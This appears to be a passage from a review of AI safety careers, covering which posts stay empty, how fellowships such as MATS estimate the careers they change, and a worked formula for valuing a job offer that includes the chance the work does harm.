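The recruiters also had good reasons to be cautious. Some applicants had used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the job advertisement that they couldn't discuss the listed experience on a call. At one organisation, people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. This supports testing people on real work, but not choosing outsiders based on their CVs.

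One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified enough to advance, far more than the zero to five that Kairos and Constellation report. The manager may have been hiring for an easier post, or counting people who looked good on paper but would later have failed a test. Reading speed could also matter. Recruiters spent 30 seconds to about 5 minutes on each application, so 670 applications would take 6 to 56 hours. At 30 seconds each, a recruiter will probably notice a familiar fellowship more easily than an unfamiliar career.

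The interviewers found most of the professionals through responses to an earlier article about how hard it is to enter the field. People who got a job easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying, so the interviews can't show how often capable people fail to get in. The interviews do show that an employer's report of having no suitable applicants may partly reflect how the employer looks for them.

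Seven of the professionals came to feel they couldn't keep trying, and five focused on projects of their own. If those projects prove useful, the employers' caution has harmed the field less than it would seem from the rejections.

### Which posts would stay empty

Junior research jobs are the least likely to stay empty. When dozens of qualified people apply, an applicant who turns the job down will almost certainly be replaced, although the replacement may do it less well. Kairos and Constellation think that additional researchers outside the top 10 per cent are becoming less valuable, but they wrote this in a post launching a programme for other kinds of staff, so they had a reason to stress it. An organisation with nobody to supervise a junior researcher will probably not advertise the job at all.

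Research managers are harder to find, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers. When an organisation can't hire one, a researcher may take over the management out of a sense of duty. If that takes two days a week, hiring a manager frees 40 per cent of the researcher's time, on top of any improvement in the management. The new manager can therefore have a large counterfactual impact even if the organisation chart showed no vacancy. Employers disagree about whether someone from another field could learn the job in a few weeks.

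Some policy posts are much harder to fill than others. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 445 people applied for the policy and strategy track, though applicants could choose several tracks. Mentors ranked 30 of them, and 17 received offers from the programme. Junior posts in policy research are therefore likely to attract enough good candidates.

Jobs that involve working directly with governments are different. MATS found that many technically strong candidates don't know how agencies and legislatures work, which is hard to learn without working in one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished evidence of high demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. A post in Washington that requires ten years' experience in Congress and an understanding of AI evaluations could easily stay open for months. But the review's conclusions are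 least certain for policy, and its most detailed public source on policy hiring dates from 2023.

The evidence for long vacancies is strongest for senior operations posts, such as head of operations or chief of staff. Employers usually have to choose between committed beginners and experienced people with no particular commitment to AI safety. A vacancy in one of these posts can stop an organisation from growing, because nobody has time to run recruitment or set up the systems that a larger staff needs. A good head of operations might therefore make it possible to hire several researchers. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* also lists operations staff among those most in demand, along with communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who work with policymakers.

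Even for operations roles, employers' experiences differ. The leader of one small, established research organisation said that hiring operations staff was not among its main problems, and that it had filled its latest vacancy through a referral. A candidate for such a post could ask how the employer last filled it. If it was through a referral, the next vacancy may also be filled quickly.

New programmes may reduce the shortage of non-research staff, though probably not of senior staff. Kairos and Constellation planned to train 15 to 30 people in the summer of 2026, and MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn programme. Three months of training can give someone contacts and knowledge of the field, but not ten years of experience running an organisation.

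There are perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, so one more can make a noticeable difference. Grantmakers say they miss promising projects because they lack the time to consider them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Coefficient Giving has struggled to find good candidates. However, funders hire some people early in their careers. Julian Hazell described his job at Coefficient Giving as his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school.

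A grantmaker interviewed for the review said that senior people often give up too much other valuable work if they move into grantmaking, so it usually makes more sense to hire someone young and train them. Critics reply that some people who fund policy work have little experience of doing it. If the first choice for a grantmaking post refuses, the funder may therefore hire someone less experienced or leave the post open until the next round. The funder would still have the money, but it would make some grants later or with less scrutiny.

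Funders may also be growing almost as fast as they can. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. The review's guess is that faster growth could lower quality. If so, one more good applicant might only bring forward a hire that the funder would have made six months later.

### What employers said a hire was worth

Employers made similar complaints in the late 2010s, when AI safety jobs were a small part of the effective altruism movement. A survey asked leaders of the movement's organisations how much money they would need to receive today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire not working for them, or for anyone else, for the next three years. About twenty-five organisations answered, and the amounts were very high. On a scale from 0 to 4, leaders rated the lack of talented people as a constraint at 2.8 and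 the lack of money at 1.5.

Many readers concluded from this that the movement badly needed more applicants, but some people with excellent academic records and strong commitment were applying for five or more jobs and getting none. One of them guessed that about half the organisations he had applied to were surprised by how strong the other applicants were. In a survey of the movement, 353 people said they had applied for a job at one of its organisations, while only 207 currently worked at one.

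Organisations can value a hire highly and still reject many applicants, because a very valuable hire may be only slightly better than the runner-up. The question didn't specify whether the employer could replace the person, so the leaders may have interpreted it differently.

Leaders may also have given the average value of their staff instead of the marginal value, which is lower if colleagues can take over the most important tasks of someone who leaves. They had reasons to give a high figure, since it makes the jobs look important and the organisation look like a good place to donate, and they didn't have to give up any money to back their answers.

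The survey answers are some evidence that leaders valued their staff, but an applicant today can't use them to estimate how much she would add. Most of the organisations' problems and many of their jobs have changed since then, and the surveys covered much more than AI safety.

### What nobody has published

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the broadest review of the evidence, but it was written by one person who had been in the field for four months and who invited corrections. Its section on grantmaking relies heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and most of the rest relies heavily on MATS and its staff member Ryan Kidd. Coefficient Giving also helps fund MATS and is the main funder of Transformer. Several sources that seem to agree may therefore be repeating the views of the same small group.

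The review found almost no public information on what policy organisations need, or on hiring by funders other than Coefficient Giving. It also found no solid evidence on whether the field has enough leaders and founders. An organisation that can't find a new leader may promote a researcher who would have preferred to stay in research, which hides the shortage from outsiders.

To estimate their counterfactual impact, applicants would need to know how often an employer's first choice refuses, whether the employer then hires the runner-up, how long the post stays open if it doesn't, and what the rejected finalists do next. Employers know most of this about their own vacancies but rarely publish it. Kairos and Constellation didn't name the organisations behind their figures because they hadn't asked permission to disclose the results. MATS's table of applicants at each stage is a good model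 for other employers, and adding the number of weeks each post stayed empty would make such a table much more useful to someone deciding whether to accept an offer.

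## How training programmes estimate the careers they change

Field-builders usually justify bringing more people into AI safety with the multiplier argument that a year spent bringing in several people may do more good than a year of research or policy work.

### The multiplier argument

Suppose a field-builder reaches n people in a year and raises each one's chance of entering the field by d. Each person who enters because of her does L years of useful work, and a year of that work is worth q times a year of the direct work she could have done herself. Her year of field-building is then worth

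n × d × L × q

years of her own direct work. With 20 people, an increase of five percentage points, four years of work each, and newcomers half as useful as she is, the result is 2, so field-building does twice as much good. If she raises their chances by only two points, the result is 0.8 and she should have done the direct work.

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) argues that many of the people who narrowly get hired by METR, GovAI, Apollo Research and similar organisations could found a field-building organisation or join one early, and would do more good there. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds field-building and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

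Most of Bergal's case concerns d. She thinks fairly simple programmes reliably change people's careers, even though careers might seem too chaotic to steer. Unlike a book or video, which usually has to be exceptional to reach many people, a retreat or course can have a sizeable effect without being exceptional, largely because newcomers get to talk to people who already do the work. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, and came to think the capacity-building team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. She believes technical grants have improved since then, and admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two.

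Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that people capable of founding such organisations should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many of the hires she had in mind could do so. That is a serious gap in the argument, because someone who is good at testing AI models may be bad at persuading students to come to a retreat.

Coefficient Giving surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023. Respondents included staff at AI companies and AI safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They named the four most important influences on their career without seeing a list of options. In 2023, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

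| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents, out of 329 |
|---|---|
| A university group | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| MATS | 6 |

MATS is low on the list partly because it was new. The answers mostly describe what happened between 2020 and 2022, and Bergal warns against treating them as current. She also notes that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people may think of Coefficient Giving's grantees more readily when Coefficient Giving is asking.

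Correcting for these problems still wouldn't give a value for d, because people who named a university group might have found the field without it. The survey also left out students who came to the same meetings but went into other careers, such as banking.

### What an alumni figure leaves out

In a post inviting applications, MATS reported that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. For every 100 alumni, if 75 of the 80 doing this work would have done it anyway, MATS added 5 careers. If 40 would have, it added 40.

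A programme can raise the share of its alumni who enter the field by admitting people who had already decided to enter it. Suppose one fellowship takes 100 committed applicants, of whom 80 enter the field and 70 would have entered without it. Another takes 100 undecided people, of whom 30 enter and 5 would have entered anyway. The second fellowship adds 25 careers and the first adds 10, even though far fewer of the second's alumni enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly says that fellows who are not strongly committed are less likely to stay, but that a programme has more room to change what they do.

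The organisers of a 2022 online course in AI alignment tried to estimate how many participants entered the field because of it. They admitted 342 people and judged from the applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked up the participants online, sent them a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The organisers credited the course with the other 20, who had shown no interest in an AI safety career.

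So 36 per cent of participants were in the field, though only about 6 per cent of participants were there because of the course. At £440 a student, each additional career cost about £7,500, which is very cheap if the estimate is roughly right. The 20 additional careers are 16 per cent of the 123 participants in the field, not far from the 10 per cent effect that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's alumni.

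The estimate could be too high, because ChatGPT came out during 2022 and might have interested some of the 20 in AI safety anyway. It could also be too low, because many people who plan to enter a field give up. If a quarter of the 85 would have given up without the course, the number of additional careers rises from 20 to about 41.

The organisers also believe that they helped the 85 find useful jobs sooner. Julian Hazell, the former grantmaker, told Bergal that he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a GovAI fellowship got him there much faster. Such gains are worth counting as extra working time, but not as whole careers. If the course gave each of the 85 an extra six months, it added about 43 years of work, whereas twenty new careers of five years each would add 100.

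### Asking the participants

Most programmes that estimate their effect do so by asking participants what they would have done without the programme. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows this at the start of the programme, when gratitude was less likely to bias their answers.

| What fellows would probably have done that winter | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
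| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Classes | 13% |

Up to 37 per cent would therefore have been doing independent alignment research without MATS. This gives only a rough idea of the programme's effect on careers, because someone who would have spent the winter at a technology company might have joined a safety team in the spring. MATS mainly replaced another programme for one fellow, who otherwise expected to be on the Astra Fellowship, or working on a doctorate if Astra hadn't existed either.

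In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, though more than a third of these were working independently. Asked about their publications, 78 per cent said these would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, and the combined figure does not show how many people chose "probably".

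Only 46 per cent of the roughly 157 MATS alumni replied. The share of all alumni doing alignment research was therefore between 36 per cent, if no non-respondents were doing it, and 90 per cent, if all of them were. Public profiles can narrow that range because they show where people work, but they can't show where those people would have worked without MATS.

Alumni don't know what they would have done without the programme. They know which mentor helped them, for example, but not which other mentor they would have met if that one had been busy. They may also want a reference from the programme, which could bias their answers in its favour. People who had a bad time are probably less likely to fill in a survey, although one respondent told MATS that the programme had slowed their involvement in the field. In an unsigned analysis of its 2025 alumni survey, MATS treats the results from 123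 replies as an upper bound on its impact, because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer.

Self-reports can still help with narrower decisions. MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted, and the average answer was $2,160 a month. It then cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, and could afford about 18 more fellows. The alumni had all accepted the higher stipend, so their answers couldn't show how many applicants a lower one would put off, though MATS heard of one applicant who was.

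An outside evaluator removes some of these biases. AI Safety Camp, which puts participants into short research projects with a mentor, paid the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. This is far below the 80 per cent that MATS reports, but the camp is shorter and meant for newcomers to the field. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. They also let its organisers comment before publication.

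### Comparing people on either side of the line

A programme could learn more about its effect on careers by comparing the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. Suppose it scores its applicants and takes everyone with 60 points or more. Applicants with 59 and 61 points are probably very similar, so if many more of those with 61 are in the field three years later, the programme is the likely reason. Education economists use this method to study universities that admit students above a minimum test score.

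No AI safety programme seems to have published a study comparing its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reviewed 17 programmes and found none that had made this comparison, though all 17 score applicants and have their contact details. Only two of them publish the response rates for their surveys. Coefficient Giving has reportedly examined MATS's impact in detail for its own use, so better evidence may exist unpublished.

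MATS put 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. It could compare their later careers with those of the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers. If 80 per cent of the people with offers and 60 per cent of those on the waiting list were later working on AI safety, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. One round could only just detect a large effect, but four similar rounds would cut the margin to 8 points.

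MATS also used a combined score to decide which applicants to its empirical track would reach the mentors, and about 600 did. The score is a single number, so the cut-off is clear, but mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of that group. People just above the cut-off therefore had practically no more chance of a place than people just below it, and comparing them would reveal nothing about the programme.

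Some people will decline their offers, and some on the waiting list will take their places. This shrinks the difference in careers between the groups, but researchers can correct for it by dividing that difference by the difference in participation. If 95 per cent of the people with offers took part and 15 per cent of those on the waiting list did, a 16-point difference in careers would imply that taking part had an effect of 16 / 0.8 = 20 points.

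Even a large and well-run comparison has some important limits:

- It measures the effect on people near the line. The best applicants might have gained more from the programme, or might have entered the field without any help.
- Rejected applicants may join another fellowship. The comparison then shows what one programme adds to all the others, and says little about what fellowships achieve together.
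- Rejection may discourage people. A programme that drove its near misses out of the field would look more effective.
- People in the two groups may compete for the same jobs.

Competition for jobs is the hardest problem to solve. Suppose employers will hire 40 of the 126 people in the comparison, whatever MATS does. Without the programme, each group would get 20 of the jobs. With it, the fellows get 30 and the others get 10. The programme's effect then looks large, because 48 per cent of the fellows work in the field and only 16 per cent of the others do, but the field has 40 new people with or without the programme. It gains only if the fellows do the jobs better than the people they displaced.

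A small lottery would give programmes more similar groups of admitted and rejected applicants to compare. A programme could admit its clear favourites as usual, then fill the last ten places at random from thirty applicants whom the mentors can't choose between. Mentors might dislike this, but they would probably lose little, because application data predict later performance poorly.

### Who gets the credit

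Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS, where he developed Apollo's research agenda and found its first staff. He also credited personal grants that let him start AI safety research, people who encouraged him, and donors who provided the starting capital. If all of these, including MATS, were necessary, the whole of Apollo counts as the counterfactual impact of each one.

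Suppose a student enters AI safety after a university group interests her in the field, a fellowship trains her and a funder pays for her first year. She would have become a banker if any one of the three had been missing. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of one career, and adding their impacts together gives three careers for one student.

The Shapley value divides credit for a result so that the shares add up to one. Each party's share is the average amount by which the result rises when that party joins, taken over every order in which the three could join. Because the career happens only once all three have joined, the last to join gets credit for the whole career. Each party is last in two of the six possible orders, so its share is 2/6, or a third.

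The shares change if one party is easy to replace. Suppose the funder isn't needed and the student still needs the university group, but either of two fellowships would be enough.

| Party | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 1 | 2/3 |
| Fellowship A | 0 | 1/6 |
| Fellowship B | 0 | 1/6 |

Closing either fellowship alone would change nothing, because the student would go to the other. Each fellowship could therefore correctly estimate its own counterfactual impact as zero and shut down, but if both did so, the career would be lost.

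Counterfactual impact is the right figure for a party whose choice won't affect what the others do. If the university group and the funder are already committed, the fellowship would add one career by taking part, so it would be a mistake to refuse because its Shapley value is only a third of a career.

The figure misleads when several parties are deciding together. Suppose the career is worth as much as a 300,000-dollar donation, and the group, the fellowship and the funder would each have to spend 120,000 dollars on it. Each would count the full 300,000 dollars as its own gain and go ahead, so together they would spend 360,000 dollars for 300,000 dollars' worth of good. With Shapley values, each would count only 100,000 dollars of benefit and decline.

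A funder such as Coefficient Giving, which supports MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many university groups, will count some people several times if it adds up the careers that each grantee claims. An analyst who reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships found that 139 of them (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Shapley values are useful for totalling careers across grantees and for dividing praise or prize money. But to decide whether to end a grant, the funder still has to ask what would happen without it.

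Shapley values also depend on which parties are counted. The student's own decision was as necessary as the fellowship, and counting her reduces each share from a third to a quarter. Counting her first employer as well reduces it to a fifth. The fellowship did the same thing in every case, so a programme shouldn't expand or shrink because more parties were counted.

### Two years from planning to useful work

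A programme that starts recruiting in January 2027 might take three months to choose its fellows and three to train them. Many would then continue their projects for another six months, as 75 of the 98 people in one MATS round did through an extension. If they then need six months to find a job and six more to become useful in it, they would start doing useful work in January 2029. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2030, they would have two years of useful work before then. A programme that took one year to get people to that stage would give them three.

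In the discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter answered a question about timelines by saying that many people, including some university students, go from first interest to useful work in under a year. This may be truer of the most successful people than of typical ones. Another commenter, who expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Someone replied that research accounts for very little of the good that people do in AI safety. If both are right, a programme should teach less research and more policy and communication.

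Because of the delay, organisers must guess in 2027 which skills employers will lack in 2029. They must also learn from old results. The 2023 survey describes influences from 2020 to 2022, and the 80 per cent figure covers people who left MATS before 2025. If a programme waits two years to see how its alumni are doing, then spends two more training the next group, its graduates enter a job market four years newer than the one that shaped their course.

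MATS plans mainly for its next round. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 per cent of its fellows' presentations were on interpretability, and it decided to reduce that share. It can do so quickly by choosing different mentors, since fellows learn whatever their mentors are working on. A university can't change a three-year degree as quickly. But mentors' current projects show what the field needs now, which may differ from what it needs when the fellows are looking for jobs.

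### Students or experienced staff

Student programmes are easy to expand. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Kairos supported AI safety groups at many universities when it had only three employees, while nobody has found a similarly scalable way to recruit experienced people. Students are also often undecided about their careers, so a conversation or a course can change their plans more easily. Experienced people, however, may start useful work sooner, and some can supervise others.

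No programme seems to have published outcomes that would allow a fair comparison between training students and training experienced professionals, but an invented example shows what the comparison would depend on. A field-builder can train 50 students or 15 professionals for the same money. The student programme adds 8 careers, each producing one unit of good per year, starting after two years. The professional programme adds 3 careers, each producing two units per year, starting after six months.

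| Years until transformative AI | Good from the student programme | Good from the professional programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 6.5 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 64 | 57 |

The professionals may already have been doing good. One commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people, or a career in public health, should move to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. If each of the three professionals gives up one unit of good a year by moving, the student programme has the greater impact after only 2.6 years. Recruiting an engineer from an advertising company avoids most of this loss.

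Programmes for professionals can also take credit for people who would have moved into AI safety anyway. Ruth had decided to send five applications before any programme contacted her. If she then joined a programme and got a job in AI safety, her fifteen years' experience and new job would look very good in its alumni figures. But the programme would have changed her career only if it got her an offer that she couldn't have got alone.

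### When jobs and mentors are the limit

The multiplier argument holds only if the field can use the people it gains. If there are already more trained juniors than jobs, a programme that adds ten good candidates doesn't add ten careers. Suppose four of them get jobs, displacing people who would have been 80 per cent as good and who then leave the field. The gain is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of a career, less than a tenth of the ten careers the programme would claim.

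Fellowships also take senior researchers' time away from their own work. When MATS asked mentors about taking one more fellow, 95 per cent said it would slow their own projects. If a mentor spends 12 working days on each fellow, and one fellow in ten enters the field because of the programme, each additional career takes 120 days of mentoring, or about half a working year. That is worthwhile for a career that lasts ten years, but not if the new researcher has only a year of useful work before transformative AI arrives, or displaces someone nearly as good.

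Defenders of field-building reply that the limits can change. A commenter on Bergal's post expects donations from Anthropic's staff to change them, and argues for starting programmes now because they take time to set up. This is a good reason to train people before the jobs exist, but the trainees bear most of the risk that the money doesn't come.

Some alumni create jobs. MATS reported that 10 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 had co-founded AI safety organisations that were still active. A founder who raises new money and hires ten people eases the shortage of jobs but may worsen the shortage of experienced managers.

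Programmes can also produce mentors. In the winter of 2023–24, 16 of the 23 MATS mentors were new to the programme, and mentors estimated that their supervision had improved by 18 per cent on average. Some of the 16 had probably supervised people elsewhere. But if a quarter of the 16 would otherwise never have started supervising, the field gained four supervisors, who could train people it would otherwise have had to turn away.

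## Estimating the value of one job offer, including the chance of harm

Suppose an AI safety organisation offers Ruth an engineering job and she has a week to answer. She can't be certain what would happen if she refused, but she can use a rough formula to work out which unknowns are worth asking about.

### The formula

For one year of work,

net value = V × [u + (1 − u) × (g + d)] − A.

- V is the value of what the job produces with her in it.
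- u is the chance that the post would stay empty if she refused.
- g is her lead over the person the employer would otherwise hire, as a share of V.
- d is the net value that this person adds elsewhere because she took the job, also as a share of V.
- A is the value of the best thing she could do instead, including her donations.

The part in square brackets is her counterfactual share of the job's output. If the post would otherwise stay empty, she gets credit for all of the output. If someone else would fill it, her share is her lead over that person plus whatever the displacement chain adds.

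Ruth originally valued the job at 10 units a year and her donations at 3. Multiplying both by ten gives V = 100 and A = 30. Suppose she also guesses that u is 0.2, g is 0.15 and d is 0.2. Her counterfactual share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48, so the offer is worth 48 − 30 = 18 units more than staying where she is.

That result depends heavily on the guesses for u, g and d. With lower guesses (0.05, 0.05 and 0.1), the offer is worth about 11 units less than staying, and with higher ones (0.5, 0.4 and 0.4), it is worth 60 units more. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with the others kept at Ruth's first guesses.

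| Input | Range | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.05 to 0.5 | 8 to 38 |
| g | 0.05 to 0.4 | 10 to 38 |
| d | 0.1 to 0.4 | 10 to 34 |
| A | 60 down to 15 | −12 to 33 |
| V | 50 to 200 | −6 to 66 |

Halving V makes the offer worse than staying (the break-even point is V = 62.5), but no single change to u, g or d within these ranges does. Few people can estimate the value of a job to within a factor of two, so Ruth should spend at least as much effort estimating what the job would achieve as working out who else might do it.

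The lowest guesses for g and d are also unlikely to both be right. If the runner-up is strong, g is small, but a strong runner-up would tend to do well elsewhere, which makes d large. If u and g are both 0.05 and d is 0.4, the offer is worth 18 units again.

A and u are easy to get wrong. A should include only what Ruth would give up by taking the job. If she would still donate 10 units' worth from her new salary, A is 20 and the offer is worth 28. And u should include delays in filling the job. If she would stay for two years, and the employer would certainly find someone else after six months, u is 0.25.

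### What to ask the employer

Ruth can narrow most of these guesses with a few questions.

| Question | Input |
|---|---|
| What happened the last time your first choice refused a job like this? | u |
| How far apart were the finalists on the work test, and on which tasks? | g |
| Where did the finalists from your previous round end up? | d |
| What did the last person in this post change, and what would the team drop without it? | V |

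Suppose the employer answers that a runner-up scored almost as well as Ruth and is ready to start. Ruth lowers u and g to 0.05 each, which makes the offer about 1 unit worse than staying if d is still 0.2. As in her original comparison, the choice then depends on what the runner-up would do next. The offer is 18 units better than staying if d is 0.4, but 20 units worse if d is 0.

The employer may not know his plans, and shouldn't discuss them if it does. But it can say whether earlier finalists found other work in the field, so the table includes a question about the previous round.

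To estimate A, Ruth has to ask other people. A grantmaker could tell her what an organisation would do with an extra 40,000 dollars. If employing someone as useful as Ruth costs about 133,000 dollars a year, her donation pays for 30 per cent of such a post, which fits A = 30. This assumes that the organisation could find that person and that the extra post would be as valuable as the one on offer.

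### One attempt at a total in dollars

So far, V's units have had meaning only within the comparison. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure it in donations. He estimated that he would have to donate about 5.1 million dollars a year to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities in global health, to match a career in AI safety research.

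He multiplied together a chain of factors:

| Factor | Hazem's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A forecast he attributed to the wrong people |
| Cut in that risk per doubling of research | 5% | A forum comment that suggested 5 to 10% |
| One graduate's work before AGI arrives | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | A 2033 date for AGI and data on Norwegian academics |
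| Counterfactual share | 30% | "A judgment call" |
| People at stake | About 90 billion | Future births, reduced for other risks of extinction |
| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000 | GiveWell |

Hazem valued the graduate's expected 3.6 years of work at 13.6 million dollars, or 3.8 million a year. He also estimated that donations to global health lose about a quarter of their value, mainly because AGI might soon end poverty anyway. Adjusting for that loss by dividing by 0.74 raises the yearly figure to 5.1 million.

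If the graduate's 1.7 years are a small addition to 15,000, the listed factors yield about 6.6 million dollars over the career, about half of the 13.6 million he reports. His total fits a different calculation, in which the whole field cuts the risk by about 15 per cent and each researcher gets an average share of the credit. That would be average value, but a person choosing a career needs marginal value. He also reports that a cut of 3 per cent per doubling, instead of 5, lowers the yearly figure to 1 million dollars, but a proportional change would lower it only to about 3 million.

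As Hazem acknowledges, nobody has measured the 5 per cent, and it is the parameter he is least confident about. It would be close to zero if the research turns out to be useless against future systems, and a single breakthrough could make it much larger.

His 30 per cent corresponds to the term in square brackets in Ruth's formula, which came to 19, 48 and 90 per cent under the three sets of guesses. Changing this factor alone could move his result from 3.3 million dollars to 15 million. As evidence that a newcomer isn't fully replaceable, he cites MATS figures in which applications grow 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. These figures seem to count against him, because at those rates the number of applicants per working researcher triples in three years, which should make each applicant easier to replace.

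The figure of 90 billion people affects the estimate even more. Counting only the 8 billion alive today, while keeping Hazem's 50 per cent chance that a catastrophe would be permanent, gives about 230,000 dollars a year. That is still more than most people can donate, but a successful entrepreneur could donate that much, and Hazem was comparing research with entrepreneurship.

Hazem had attributed the 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. In May 2026 a member told him that the group's actual estimate was 25 per cent. The group had also never made the January 2026 forecast of AGI that he cited. Hazem doesn't know where the 0.75 came from and suspects he failed to check a number while using the AI model Claude to find sources. He added a correction but left the rest of the article unchanged, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

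Using the correct figure would multiply his result by 33, to about 170 million dollars a year. He was looking for a cautious lower limit, so the correction strengthens his argument that AI safety research beats donating to global health. The error also shows that the total is of little use for judging a particular job. It went unnoticed for more than a month because 5 million and 170 million dollars are about equally hard to check against experience.

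### Why two jobs are easier to compare

Most of what Hazem had to guess is the same for every job in AI safety research. Write the value of a job as

R × w × c,

where R stands for everything the jobs share (the risk, the effect of research on it and the number of people at stake), w is the useful research done in the job, and c is the counterfactual share. When Ruth divides the value of one job by the value of another, R cancels out.

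Suppose one offer has w = 1.2 and c = 0.3, and another has w = 0.8 and c = 0.6. The products w × c are 0.36 and 0.48, so the second job is a third better, whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.75 per cent or 25 per cent.

If R might be ten times too high or too low, and w × c might be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the total for one job could be wrong by a factor of 15. The ratio between two jobs could be wrong by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, because R cancels. A threefold lead would exceed the largest error, but a lead of one third is too small to rely on, so Ruth could choose between these two jobs on other grounds, such as which team she would learn more from.

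This works less well when the jobs reduce risk in different ways. The assumption that each doubling of research cuts risk by 5 per cent doesn't apply to a lobbying job, so it still affects the comparison. Timelines also affect it if one job would have its effect in 2027 and the other in 2032. Hazem thought of extending his calculator to careers in pandemic and nuclear safety, but he would act on a comparison between such different fields only if one came out at least five times better.

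Donations to AI safety organisations share most of R with a job in the field, while donations to GiveWell's charities don't. The two kinds of donation are easy to confuse. Stephen McAleese, who counted the field's staff, at first took Hazem's result as a reason to prefer research over donating to AI safety, until another reader pointed out that the comparison was with donations to global health.

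Ruth can't tell from a ratio whether either job is worth taking. If this kind of research increased the risk, R would be negative, and the job with the higher product would do more harm.

### When the work might do harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's post that all the difficulty lies in making the effect positive. He thinks useless safety work does harm by distracting people, and work whose success is exaggerated does more harm by giving them false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thinks much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He wouldn't advise anyone to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same.

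Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the job on offer would do 100 units of harm instead of 100 units of good. The expected value of V falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. With her first guesses for the other inputs, the offer is worth 0.48 × 60 − 30, or about −1, so she should stay where she is. The offer is worth taking only if the chance of harm is below about 19 per cent. If she minds doing harm twice as much as she values doing the same amount of good, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent.

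She should check whether her alternative carries the same risk, because her donations would pay for similar research at other organisations. If that research also has a 20 per cent chance of doing equal harm, A falls from 30 to 18 and the offer is worth 11 units more than staying. The calculation also assumes that the displaced candidate's work elsewhere is as risky as hers. If his 20 units of good are certain, the offer beats safe donations by about 5 units. A chance of harm counts against an offer only to the extent that it exceeds the chance of harm in the alternatives.

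Few people have put numbers on that chance. A reader of Hazem's post pointed him to a model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Under its default settings, a small project on misaligned AI has a 96.4 per cent chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70 per cent likely to be good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the project is worth 40 per cent of what it would be worth if it couldn't do harm. The defaults are assumptions that users can change, so they aren't evidence that 30 per cent of projects that have an effect do harm. But applying that 40 per cent to Ruth's offer would make it 11 units worse than donations that can't do harm.

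### Safety jobs at companies that build frontier AI

People in the field disagree most about the chance of harm when the employer is building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A safety researcher at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic may reduce the danger from the next model, help the company build it sooner, or both.

The case against joining, made in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, is that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work either helps with this research or serves as an excuse for it. The paper's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings are used to train it. Researchers developed the method to make models behave as intended, and it turned out to be a breakthrough for selling chatbots. Tests for dangerous abilities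 can have a similar effect if engineers use them as targets for the next model.

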